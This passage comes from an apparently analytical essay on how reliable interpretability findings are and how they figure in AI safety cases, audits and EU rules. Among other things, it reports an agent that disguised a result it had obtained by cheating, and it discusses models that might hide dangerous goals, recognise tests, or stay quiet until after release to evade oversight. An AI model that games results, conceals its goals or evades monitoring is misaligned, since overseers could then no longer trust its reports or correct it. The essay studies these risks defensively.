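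The estimate of the edge-by-metric component draws on 1,600 combinations of 400 edges and four metrics, but it can be less precise than that number suggests. The standard formulas assume that a metric's effect on one edge's score is unrelated to its effect on another's. If one metric raises the scores of all the edges in the late layers, those increases are closer to a single observation than to hundreds, and the calculated interval will be too narrow.

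The method for computing the interval also matters. In *A Monte Carlo Study of Confidence Interval Methods for Generalizability Coefficient*, Jiang, Raymond and colleagues (2022) compared several kinds of bootstrap on simulated tests with 100 people, 20 items and two raters, where they knew the true coefficient. The parametric bootstrap fits the model, generates new datasets from it, and re-estimates the coefficient in each. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time in crossed designs, for both continuous and yes-or-no scores. Intervals from resampling rows of the original data contained it only 26% of the time for continuous scores and 61% for yes-or-no scores. Parametric intervals were less accurate for facets with few levels. In simulations with only three or five raters, the intervals for the rater variance contained the true value about 82% of the time.

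*Safety Under Scaffolding* also used resampling, though it resampled whole models instead of rows, so Jiang and colleagues' percentages don't apply to it directly. But resampling five models can only produce mixtures of those five, so the true uncertainty about other models may be larger than the resampling estimate.

### Planning the next study

Brennan advises reporting error variances along with any coefficient. One reason to do so is that a second team can use the variance components to decide whether to collect more prompts or more metrics, which it can't do from a coefficient of 0.80 alone.

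The team should plan with the intervals and not just the estimates. Suppose the edge-by-metric component in the invented example, estimated at 3, has an interval from 2 to 6. With ten prompt samples and four metrics, Eρ² is 0.80 at the estimate, 0.84 at the low end of the interval, and 0.69 at the high end. To reach 0.80 even at the high end, the team needs eight metrics instead of four.

If eight defensible metrics don't exist, the developer can narrow the claim to the metrics that do and treat them as fixed. If they do exist, the developer can run the larger design and compare its reliability with the projection, as Gui did with actual sets of scoring systems. A large gap would suggest that the new metrics differ from the old ones in ways the first study couldn't have detected.

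## Why a repeatable finding can still be wrong

A team that runs the larger study may well reach a coefficient of 0.80. Its edge scores would then be similar with other prompts and metrics, but the team could still be wrong about which edges matter, because reliability only sets an upper limit on how accurate a finding can be.

### How low reliability limits validity

The limit follows from classical test theory, in which an observed score X is a true score T plus an error E. Let Y be something the team wants an edge's score to predict, such as the damage done by disabling that edge in everyday use. If the error is unrelated to Y, the covariance of X and Y comes entirely from T, so:

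corr(X, Y) = cov(T, Y) / (σ(X) × σ(Y)) = corr(T, Y) × σ(T)/σ(X)

Reliability is σ²(T)/σ²(X), so the last ratio is its square root. Since no correlation can exceed 1:

corr(X, Y) ≤ √reliability

In the invented study with one prompt sample and one metric, the reliability was 0.33, so the scores can't correlate above 0.58 with any other variable. With ten samples and four metrics, the ceiling is 0.89. Scores reach the ceiling when that variable is their own true score, because reliability equals the squared correlation between scores and true scores, as *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) notes.

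The ceiling is lower if Y is also measured with error. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the general formula, in which the observed correlation equals the correlation between the true scores times the square root of each reliability. If the measure of damage has a reliability of 0.5, the ceiling in the first design falls from 0.58 to 0.41. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old textbook, advises judging a correlation against this ceiling, not against 1.

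Researchers sometimes divide an observed effect by the same square root to estimate what they would have found with perfect measures. In Ellis's example, an observed effect of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.25 give a corrected effect of 0.80. The correction can be badly wrong when the reliability is close to zero or poorly estimated. For measurements derived from AI models, *Measured or Real?* (2026) proposes a procedure that makes no correction unless both reliabilities are statistically distinguishable from zero, and then uses their upper confidence limits to keep the correction small. Even a sound correction describes a measure the developer doesn't have, so a safeguard built from the actual edge scores is still limited by the quality of those scores.

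The bound also assumes that the error is unrelated to Y. If a team scores edges and measures the damage on the same prompts, chance features of those prompts can affect both measurements. The correlation can then exceed the bound even if the scores don't predict the damage on new prompts.

High reliability does not guarantee that a finding is valid. A team could rank a model's edges alphabetically by name and get the same ranking every time. The reliability would be 1, but the team would learn nothing about how the model works. Repeating a measurement also doesn't remove a consistent bias. In an example from the Personality Project, a psychology website, students add a year to their age or subtract one according to a coin toss. Averaging the results of many tosses gives their real ages, but if the coin favored adding a year, the average would be too high no matter how many times they tossed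 it.

Under some conditions, raising reliability lowers validity. According to *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen discovered this in 1945. If every question on a test measures exactly the same thing at the same difficulty, pupils get either all of them right or all of them wrong, and the test can only sort them into two groups. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, thought that people had greatly exaggerated how often this happens in real tests. But a team studying circuits could do something similar by dropping every metric whose results conflict with those of its preferred metric.

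### Explanations of a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis identified parts of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content. The researchers had deliberately left out the usual correction for running many tests at once, and without that correction some tests will succeed by chance.

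In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem in a form that is harder to fix. Their remedy is to run the whole analysis again on networks with the same design but random weights, which can't contain any learned mechanism. The results show how good a finding looks when there is nothing to find:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number of random networks)

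With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Researchers trained probes to read whether a film review is positive or negative from the activity of BERT, an early Google language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on networks with random weights. A review containing "awful" produces different activity from one that doesn't, even in a random network, so a probe can pick up the words when the network has computed nothing about sentiment. Repeating the BERT test on new reviews would give similar accuracy, so it would not reveal the mistake of treating that accuracy as evidence that BERT had computed sentiment.

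Other findings held up against the random networks, including one that probes identify parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers. In a small Pythia model, probes for the location of named places explained about 45% of the variation using the word representations alone, and 38% after those representations had passed through random layers. Probes on the trained model's last layers explained clearly more than either, so the model had learned some geography beyond what the word representations contained.

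Sparse autoencoders have done worse in comparisons between trained and random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, automated descriptions of the features scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while features in trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, but the standard score didn't reflect this difference.

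*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. Its baselines had key parts frozen at random values or kept close to those values during training. They scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. However, one baseline was only partly random, because its vectors could change during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The learned part could therefore be up to three-quarters as large as the random part.

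Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that beating a null baseline is a low bar. It shows that training made a difference, but not that the proposed explanation of that difference is right. Failing to beat one doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, because random layers pass on much of the information in the input. The choice of baseline also matters, because randomising one block of layers tests what that block contributes, while shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could have fitted any labels equally well.

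### A probe that may be reading the format

Noël showed that probes for test recognition depend heavily on prompt framing, and also checked what those probes detect. The probes are scored on synthetic, multiple-choice test questions and on real user requests that are neither, so they could distinguish the two sets by format rather than purpose.

Noël trained a classifier that only counted words and had no access to any model's activity. It separated tests from real requests with a score of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, and words such as "write" and "message" indicated a real request. Any probe that responds to the format could therefore do well without detecting whether the model recognises a test.

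A second check used probes that contained no information about evaluation. One published probe was built from 204 questions, each in two versions with the answer letter swapped. The probe was the average difference in the model's activity between the two versions. Noël randomly flipped the signs of these differences before averaging them, which removed any consistent connection with evaluation but left the rest of the method unchanged.

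These meaningless probes reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, across four models and two ways of presenting the prompts. They scored this high partly because the method reports the score from the best layer and counts a separation in either direction. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, while the meaningless probes averaged 0.220 with one presentation and 0.203 with the other. No model's published score was at least two standard deviations above the meaningless probes' average under both presentations.

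Noël's own probes show that repeatability is weak evidence that a finding is correct. Rebuilding a probe from a different half of the items, with the same framing, gave a nearly identical direction (cosine similarity 0.9995). Yet in three of seven models, the probes scored below the meaningless probes.

Noël concludes that these scores are weak evidence that models recognise tests, which leaves open the possibility that they do. Comparing the word-counting classifier with the probes is also unfair, because only the classifier was trained on the labels. A better test would match the formats by including multiple-choice questions from real users and evaluation prompts that read like ordinary requests.

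### When every prompt is a test

A finding can also be right about the prompts a team used and wrong about others. Researchers usually check by testing the circuit on a new kind of prompt, but a low score can mean either that the circuit doesn't transfer or that the discovery method's circuits don't work on those prompts at all. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports such a case for the name task in GPT-2 small. A circuit found by EAP on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit of the same size found on the three-person sentences scored even lower on them, at −0.85, so EAP's circuits of that size failed on three-person sentences regardless of which sentences they were found on.

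Safety claims are harder to support if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Every prompt in a study might look like a test, in which case the test setting is an unintended fixed facet. Suppose an edge's score has two parts, each with a variance of 4. One part is the same in tests and in everyday use, and the other is specific to the setting. With enough test prompts, the reliability approaches 1, because the part specific to tests is the same every time. But the correlation with the edge's score in everyday use is only 4/8, or 0.50. A second team using its own test prompts would get almost the same scores, so the replication would not reveal the problem.

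Taking prompts from real use should reduce the problem, but the team would still need to know whether the model treats them as real. The obvious tool is a probe that detects when the model recognizes a test, but published probes may be responding to the prompt's format instead.

### Strict tests for published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three strict statistical tests:

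- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: no edge in the circuit should matter as little as an edge added at random.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from small models that researchers had built to run a known program, and both passed all three tests. A copying circuit in a toy model passed two, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one. The GPT-2 small circuits for the name task and Greater-Than passed none. The team could remove about 20% of the edges from the name-task circuit and about half from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

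In an easier test, the same two circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits, even those containing 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues conclude that published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

The equivalence test counts how often a circuit outperforms the model, but not by how much. A circuit that is very slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails, while one that is far too strong on half the prompts and far too weak on the rest can pass. A circuit also passes if the test finds no difference, which is more likely with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't study how often that happens.

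Later studies have checked repeatability and also compared circuits with other parts of the model. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for telling living things from non-living ones. Three runs with different seeds and prompts gave circuits that overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.8 to 1. Removing the 20 top-ranked components cut faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06 in four models, while removing comparison sets left it between 0.58 and 0.76.

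This is good evidence that the models need those components for the task. But they might need the same components for many other tasks, and then calling them an animacy circuit would be misleading. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for this kind of problem in 1959, and Mechanistic Validity, an unsigned website, applies it to circuits. The circuits that two methods find for the name task should agree more than the circuits that one method finds for the name task and for Greater-Than. If they don't, the circuits may reflect the method more than the task.

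### Benchmarks with a known answer

The most direct way to test a method is to try it where researchers already know the answer. *MIB* does this in one of its two tracks, which tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable in the task. Researchers change the variable at the location the method picks and check whether the output changes as it should. A method that learns the location from labelled examples did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons.

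*MIB*'s other track ranks methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which used the same benchmark, describes the score as the area under the faithfulness curve across circuit sizes. This score lets researchers compare methods, but it doesn't test whether faithfulness is the right thing to measure.

Geng and colleagues tested that in October 2026, using ten models from InterpBench, a collection of small models trained to contain specified circuits, and four tasks in ordinary pretrained models. They compared pairs of equally sized circuits found by the same discovery method, and checked whether the more faithful circuit also gave the model's answers more often on new prompts. With the usual kind of patching, the more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts in 8.7% of pairs in the InterpBench models and 18.0% in the pretrained ones. Replacing activity with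 zeros raised these figures to 28.9% and 41.2%. In some InterpBench models, an altered circuit that reproduced less of the behaviour scored higher than the known circuit.

Geng and colleagues suspected that the patched values were disrupting the components left in the circuit. They took 100 clear cases and restored the original activity on some of the connections outside both circuits, trying up to 50 combinations for each case. In 96 cases, at least one combination reversed the preference, and the reversal held on new prompts. Their measure of behaviour has a similar weakness, since it also runs the circuit with the rest of the model patched, so a "better" circuit is only better at giving the model's answers under one kind of patching.

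### Planted mechanisms may be easier to find

Known answers usually exist because researchers put them there. In several studies, methods or circuits did better in the more artificial setting:

| What researchers measured | More artificial case | More realistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits passing all three strict tests (Shi and colleagues) | 2 of 2 built-in circuits | 0 of 4 circuits found in trained models |
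| Pairs in which faithfulness favoured the worse circuit (Geng and colleagues) | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Known features recovered by the best autoencoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | 99.9% | 43% |

Both cases in the last row are artificial. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover them. When all the features were equally common, one kind found nearly all of them. When some were much rarer than others, as in real language, the same kind found 43%, and the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. All four still explained about 71% of the variance in the data, which researchers would normally consider a good result. An autoencoder could therefore score well and still miss a rare, dangerous feature that a developer was looking for.

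These comparisons all suggest that a method's error rate on planted mechanisms underestimates its error rate on natural ones. However, none of them isolates the effect of planting. For example, the pretrained models that Geng and colleagues used also had different tasks and candidate circuits.

The same concern applies to models with planted behaviours, such as the one with a hidden objective that Marks and colleagues gave to four teams. Brief training on one behaviour may leave a compact, distinctive trace, whereas a behaviour that emerges over months of ordinary training may be spread across the model or mixed with useful abilities. Nobody has a collection of natural hidden objectives to compare with the planted ones. Failing to find a planted behaviour is good evidence against a method, but finding one is weaker evidence that the method would find a natural one.

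### Correct predictions from an unstable circuit

It is also a mistake to dismiss a finding because the circuit behind it is unstable. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found varied considerably between samples of prompts, but disabling almost any of them stopped the copying. This is consistent with the attenuation bound, which limits how well the scores of individual edges can predict properties of those edges. The effect of disabling a whole circuit is a separate measurement, and it was highly repeatable.

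Unreliable scores can also support claims about averages. Ellis calculates that an experiment comparing two groups would need 42 people if the test were perfectly reliable and 388 if its reliability were 0.10. Similarly, a team might show that late-layer edges matter more on average than early-layer edges without knowing which late edges matter most. This works only if the errors average out. A metric that inflates the scores of all late edges would also make them look more important on average, and including more edges would not correct the error.

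A reviewer can accept a prediction from an unstable circuit if the developer has tested the prediction itself, on new prompts and with circuits rebuilt from scratch. Passing these tests would not show that the explanation behind the prediction is right. The coset account of group multiplication, for example, passed experiments whose results also fit a rival account. A developer may not need the right explanation to claim only that a safeguard stops a behaviour under tested conditions, but does need it when using the explanation to argue that the safeguard will also work on untested inputs.

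## How interpretability is used in safety cases and audits

How reliable a finding needs to be depends on what it supports. Developers and auditors use interpretability in at least four ways, and mistakes are more serious in some than in others.

| Use | Typical claim | Cost if the finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A lead | "This looked odd, so we tested it" | The team wastes some time |
| One of several lines of evidence | "Four kinds of check found nothing" | The case is weaker than it looks |
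| Proof of presence | "This mechanism makes the model deceive users" | The developer withdraws a safe model or repairs the wrong part |
| Proof of absence | "The model has no such mechanism" | The developer releases a dangerous model |

### Leads for other tests

Suppose an auditor notices that a feature linked to lying is active while a model summarises its own test results. The auditor can then compare the summaries with the raw results. If they don't match, the auditor can cite the mismatch as evidence without relying on the feature.

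*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends using interpretability to find an input on which the model does something plainly bad. It also warns against searching too hard, because with enough optimisation a team might be able to make any model look misaligned. An auditor who reports a bad input should therefore say how the search worked and how many inputs it covered.

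Unreliable interpretability methods can still be useful for generating leads, because a false lead usually wastes an afternoon at most. The risk is greater if the audit team also uses leads to decide what not to test. Behaviours that produced no leads are then tested less, so the team is treating the absence of a finding as evidence of safety, perhaps without noticing.

### One line of evidence among several

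Anthropic's risk reports are the clearest public example of interpretability used as supporting evidence. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the company's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 as the first safety case from a leading AI developer to address misalignment, the risk that a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend. The report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

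Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed in February 2026. It concludes that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". Much of the argument is about whether the model has dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across many situations. Anthropic makes three claims about this:

- Its training methods are unlikely to produce such goals.
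- Its assessment of the model found no evidence of them.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.

Anthropic says none of these claims is sufficient alone. Interpretability is one of four sources of evidence for the claim about the assessment, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use, and outside testing. Researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model's internals, working by hand and with semi-automated tools. Anthropic thinks this investigation would probably have caught a harmful goal that was active in a broad variety of contexts, but doesn't think it would have caught one active only in contexts the researchers didn't study. It also says it can't settle the question from the model's internals alone, just as neuroscientists can't yet rule out that a person is being deceptive.

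These are expert judgements with no measured error rate. The reliability of an open-ended investigation is also harder to estimate than that of a circuit, because researchers decide what to examine next as they go. But a second group could investigate the same model independently and compare its list of concerns with the first group's.

Anthropic says the biggest challenge is that a model might recognise a test and behave differently in it. To reduce this risk, its researchers also used interpretability in the assessment, applying steering vectors to suppress features that could lead the model to believe it was being tested. They ran most of their important tests both with and without the vectors.

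If a model behaves the same way in both versions, recognising the test may not affect its behaviour, or the vectors may have failed to suppress that recognition. Noël found that published probes for test recognition often scored little better than meaningless ones, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. Those probes were used on smaller models, and for measurement rather than steering, so the result doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's vectors. Anthropic also took its vectors from several sources, which helps if their errors differ. A stronger check would be to train a model to behave well only when it recognises a test, then see whether the vectors bring out the bad behaviour.

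Combining several lines of evidence helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose there is initially a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and two checks then find nothing. Each check would detect such a goal 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that the goal exists falls to about 0.5%. If they always miss the same goals, it falls only to about 1.6%, the same as with one check. An interpretability investigation and a behavioural test that both use artificial prompts could both miss a goal that is active only in real use. Anthropic's monitoring of real use is valuable partly because it doesn't rely on artificial prompts.

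Behavioural evidence is little help in one scenario, where a misaligned model might decide that it can't risk being caught and do nothing suspicious until long after release. Anthropic considers this very unlikely, mainly because it would expect less careful models to have failed visibly first. It says it is "further reassured" by the limited interpretability work it has done on recent models. For a model like this, even a small amount of interpretability evidence could matter more than many additional behavioural tests, so it would be worth knowing how reliable that evidence is.

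### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report with access to the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, agrees that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and that the assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals. But METR was "uncertain" about the claim that the model couldn't have hidden such goals.

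METR could accept that Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous goals and still doubt that the model had none. The lack of evidence supports the second claim only if the search would have found a dangerous goal had there been one. METR doubted this because it expected that the model could recognise artificial scenarios, and because it knew of some less serious misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. It also pointed out that Anthropic never said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would indicate dangerous goals. Without a standard set in advance, reviewers can't tell which results would have counted against the model.

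In the summary on its website, METR says it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Developers can't have that evidence before they release a new model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers more capable models, including Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The first of the new argument's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. This claim is much like the one METR had doubted in March. Several later claims depend on the first, since a clean assessment reveals little about a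 model that could have evaded it.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and its Opus 4.6 report each had a separate heading for interpretability investigations. The misalignment section of the August report has no such heading, and none of its claims mentions interpretability by name. Interpretability may still have contributed to the alignment assessment, which supports one of the four arguments against severe, hidden misalignment. Outsiders could more easily judge how much it mattered if Anthropic said whether its conclusion would change without the interpretability evidence.

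METR responded in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but it made no redactions.

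Interpretability has played a supporting part in these cases, and the reviewers' agreement has depended much more on what the models couldn't do. As models improve, it will be harder to argue that they are incapable of sabotage. Once a developer can no longer make that argument, it will have to rely more on safeguards and on evidence about the model's goals. Interpretability findings that now add some reassurance could then become essential to the case.

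### Proof that a harmful mechanism is present

A single well-supported example is enough to show that a harmful mechanism exists. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues that interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous. He points out that people interpret the same theoretical arguments about deception and power-seeking very differently. Evidence of a model carrying out a deceitful plan would be harder to dismiss than those arguments.

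In early 2026, METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to a machine-written summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, one agent disguised a result it had obtained by cheating, and features labelled "strategic manipulation" were active while it did so. The agent's behaviour is enough to show that the result was misleading, but the features add evidence that this wasn't a mistake.

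Before relying on such features, an auditor would need to know what else activates them. They might also respond to a novel about a con artist, or to any discussion of cheating. The auditor could test them on honest agents doing the same task, and suppress them to see whether the disguise disappears. The auditor needs to show that the features' labels are accurate, but not that another autoencoder would have learned the same features.

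Redwood Research doubts that this kind of evidence would persuade many people unless they also saw bad behaviour. In one of its examples, a deception probe fires more when the model has a fake opportunity to escape. In another, a tool trained to read the model's knowledge honestly predicts that an action will have terrible consequences, but people can't see why, even with an explanation. Redwood Research doesn't think this would convince enough people to take an expensive step, such as withdrawing a valuable model, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the method. It thinks internal evidence can help people interpret bad behaviour they can already see, as the features did in METR's case, but shouldn't be the main evidence.

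Redwood Research's prediction contradicts Amodei's hope for a smoking gun, unless the smoking gun includes behavioural evidence. But the prediction is about how people will react, so it could be right even if the probe is accurate. More reliable findings might change some minds, since outsiders have more reason to believe a finding that three independent teams have reproduced. They would still have to trust the teams about what the finding means.

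Redwood Research also suggests ways around the problem. Employees who accept the evidence could monitor the model more closely without having to convince anyone else. A company could also commit in advance to take certain steps if a detector fires, so that it doesn't have to settle the argument during a crisis. This commitment only works if the detector rarely gives false alarms, because a company that has withdrawn a good model over a false alarm will be tempted to ignore the next warning.

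### Proof that no harmful mechanism is present

In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety arguments for models that might be capable of sabotage. Roger Grosse, who wrote them, stressed that they weren't official plans and that none fully succeeded. One of the sketches relies mainly on interpretability and includes a commitment of the kind Redwood Research describes.

The method starts with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Researchers then look for "features of high concern", such as one for the intention to carry out a harmful plan. To find them, they use automated descriptions of the features and check which features activate when someone instructs the model to misbehave or alters its internal activity to make it misbehave. The company then monitors these features during all internal and external use of the model. If they activate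 more than a handful of times, it withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. To test the method, a red team tries to build a model that misbehaves in a particular context without being caught.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find these high-concern features. Dictionary learning generally finds only features that are active somewhere in its training data. But these features must almost never be active in ordinary use, or the company would have to withdraw the model, so ordinary data may contain no examples to learn from.

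Goldowsky-Dill suggested several ways to get examples:

- learn the features from the model as it was before safety training
- record the model's activity while it reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it didn't write
- prompt the model to behave badly, although a safe model should refuse to do anything catastrophic
- steer the model's internal activity towards bad behaviour

All of these assume that a feature found in artificial conditions would also be active during real sabotage. Researchers could collect evidence for this assumption, but Goldowsky-Dill thought it would be difficult to become highly confident in it. The problem is easier for features of medium concern, which are harmful only in some contexts. For example, researchers might learn a deception feature from a model's harmless lies in a party game. They would still have to check that the feature is active when the model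 vouches for code after hiding a flaw in it.

Grosse agreed that finding features of high concern was an open problem. If single features were too ambiguous, the company could use a rule that combines several. For example, an alarm might go off only when a feature for harmful intent is active and features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not. Grosse also said that a similar argument could use circuits. That argument would depend on the developer having found every circuit that could produce the behaviour. Studies of GPT-2 small suggest this would be difficult, because the model has backup routes even for the name task.

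The evidence on sparse autoencoders also suggests that lists of features are incomplete. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders mostly missed rare features, and features of high concern are rare by definition. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them. A monitor can count activations only for features on its list, so a count of zero could mean that the model has no harmful intentions or that the relevant feature is missing. Repeating the count with the same list wouldn't show which explanation is right.

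### Could interpretability become reliable enough?

Amodei thinks interpretability could eventually support safety claims. The aim is a "brain scan" of a model that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In 2025, Amodei strongly expected the field to reach this aim within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

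One reason to use interpretability in safety cases and audits is that a deceptive model can tell its developers what they want to hear, but faking its internal activity may be harder. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the data that developers keep out of training so they can check a model fairly. The comparison holds only if developers don't train a model to produce reassuring interpretability results, since that might teach it to hide the warning signs. They also shouldn't consult the results too often when deciding how to change the training, because each decision leaks a little information about the test. An analyst who keeps changing the method until the result looks good creates a similar problem.

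Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda argues that its supporters are right about the flaws of behavioural tests but overlook equally serious flaws in their own methods. Models mix many concepts in the same neurons, the tools for separating them leave errors, and researchers who find no sign of deception can't easily show that they didn't miss it. Nanda doesn't expect behavioural tests to become highly reliable either, and recommends combining imperfect methods, including interpretability, which may catch problems that the others miss. Nanda allows that a breakthrough, perhaps by AI systems doing the research, could prove this forecast about reliability wrong.

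Researchers might address Nanda's concern by removing the part of a model they don't understand, so that they wouldn't have to inspect it. If they understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part, and anything hidden in the rest could do no harm. But current explanations fall far short of that standard, even for the tiny networks that combine permutations. Nanda also worries that an explanation made up of a great many rules, each harmless by itself, could still have dangerous effects that nobody foresees.

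Some of the disagreement is about what counts as reliable. Amodei's goal for 2027 is to detect "most" problems. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A test that caught 95% of serious problems would meet Amodei's goal but fall well short of Nanda's standard. Anthropic's investigation of Opus 4.6 doesn't yet meet either, because Anthropic expected it to miss harmful goals that were active only in contexts it hadn't studied.

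### What EU rules ask for

Amodei argues that it is too early for laws to mandate interpretability tests, because nobody knows what such laws should require of companies. Governments could instead require companies to disclose how they test their models, including how they use interpretability. European AI rules broadly fit this approach, since they call for documentation, explanations and rigorous evaluation but don't require developers to identify circuits.

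Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that the provider of a high-risk system must prepare. This documentation includes the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, signed and dated test reports, and an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation, which may know nothing about the system's internals, must explain clearly what role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

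A company could probably meet both requirements without any interpretability research. But if it chooses to describe a mechanism, the description could depend heavily on the method used, as Mahale found for statements written for this kind of documentation. Annex IV doesn't require providers to report how often other methods would give a different answer. It does require them to justify their performance metrics, which gives an authority a reason to ask why they chose a particular metric.

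Amendments passed in 2026 postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the documentation in Annex IV. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The right in Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

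Developers of general-purpose models such as Claude have had separate duties since August 2025. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. For the most advanced models, the code calls on developers to evaluate serious risks with high scientific and technical rigour. The three parts of this rigour are internal validity (the results are accurate in the setting of the evaluation), external validity (the results are a good guide to the model's behaviour outside that setting) and reproducibility.

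The code defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, methods, code and conditions. This is much weaker than reliability, because it holds all of these fixed. EAP-IG would easily meet this standard, however much its circuits change with new prompts. The requirement for external validity goes further, but it doesn't specify which conditions a developer should vary or how much the results may change. A regulator who wants to know whether new prompts, another metric or a second team of analysts would produce a similar circuit would have to ask for those tests specifically.

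## What level of reliability a safety claim requires

A regulator who asked for such tests would have to decide how much agreement is enough. Researchers have proposed several cut-offs for different kinds of agreement, but nobody derived any of them from the harm that releasing a dangerous model could cause.

### A Jaccard index of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts. Reporting a circuit as stable is less ambitious than using it to support a safety claim. Circuits that miss this minimum, as those in their study did on average, can still appear in a paper if the researchers add a warning about the circuits' edges.

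The mean can hide serious instability. Suppose 90 of 100 samples lead to one circuit, and the other ten lead to a second circuit that shares no edges with it. Most pairs of samples still agree, so the mean index is 0.82, which passes. A safeguard built around the more common circuit could leave the other one working. Méloux and colleagues found that results for GPT-2 small fell into clusters, so a reviewer should ask for the spread of the indices as well as the mean.

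The cut-off also covers only the choice of prompts. Méloux and colleagues separately advise researchers to try other settings and to report when a mechanism appears only under some of them, but they give no number for this.

### Agreement among defensible analyses

Mahale proposes a rule for the statements that companies might file with a regulator. A statement is "filable" at tolerance α if it is the most common one and at least 1 − α of the defensible analyses produce it, so a tolerance of 5% requires 95% agreement. The company lists every choice that a competent analyst could defend, cites a source for each option, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then reports the level of agreement and how many analyses returned nothing.

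Even the loosest tolerance considered (20%) required 80%. Mahale's own grid reached 41%, and the simplest version of the statement, with only two possible wordings, reached 73%.

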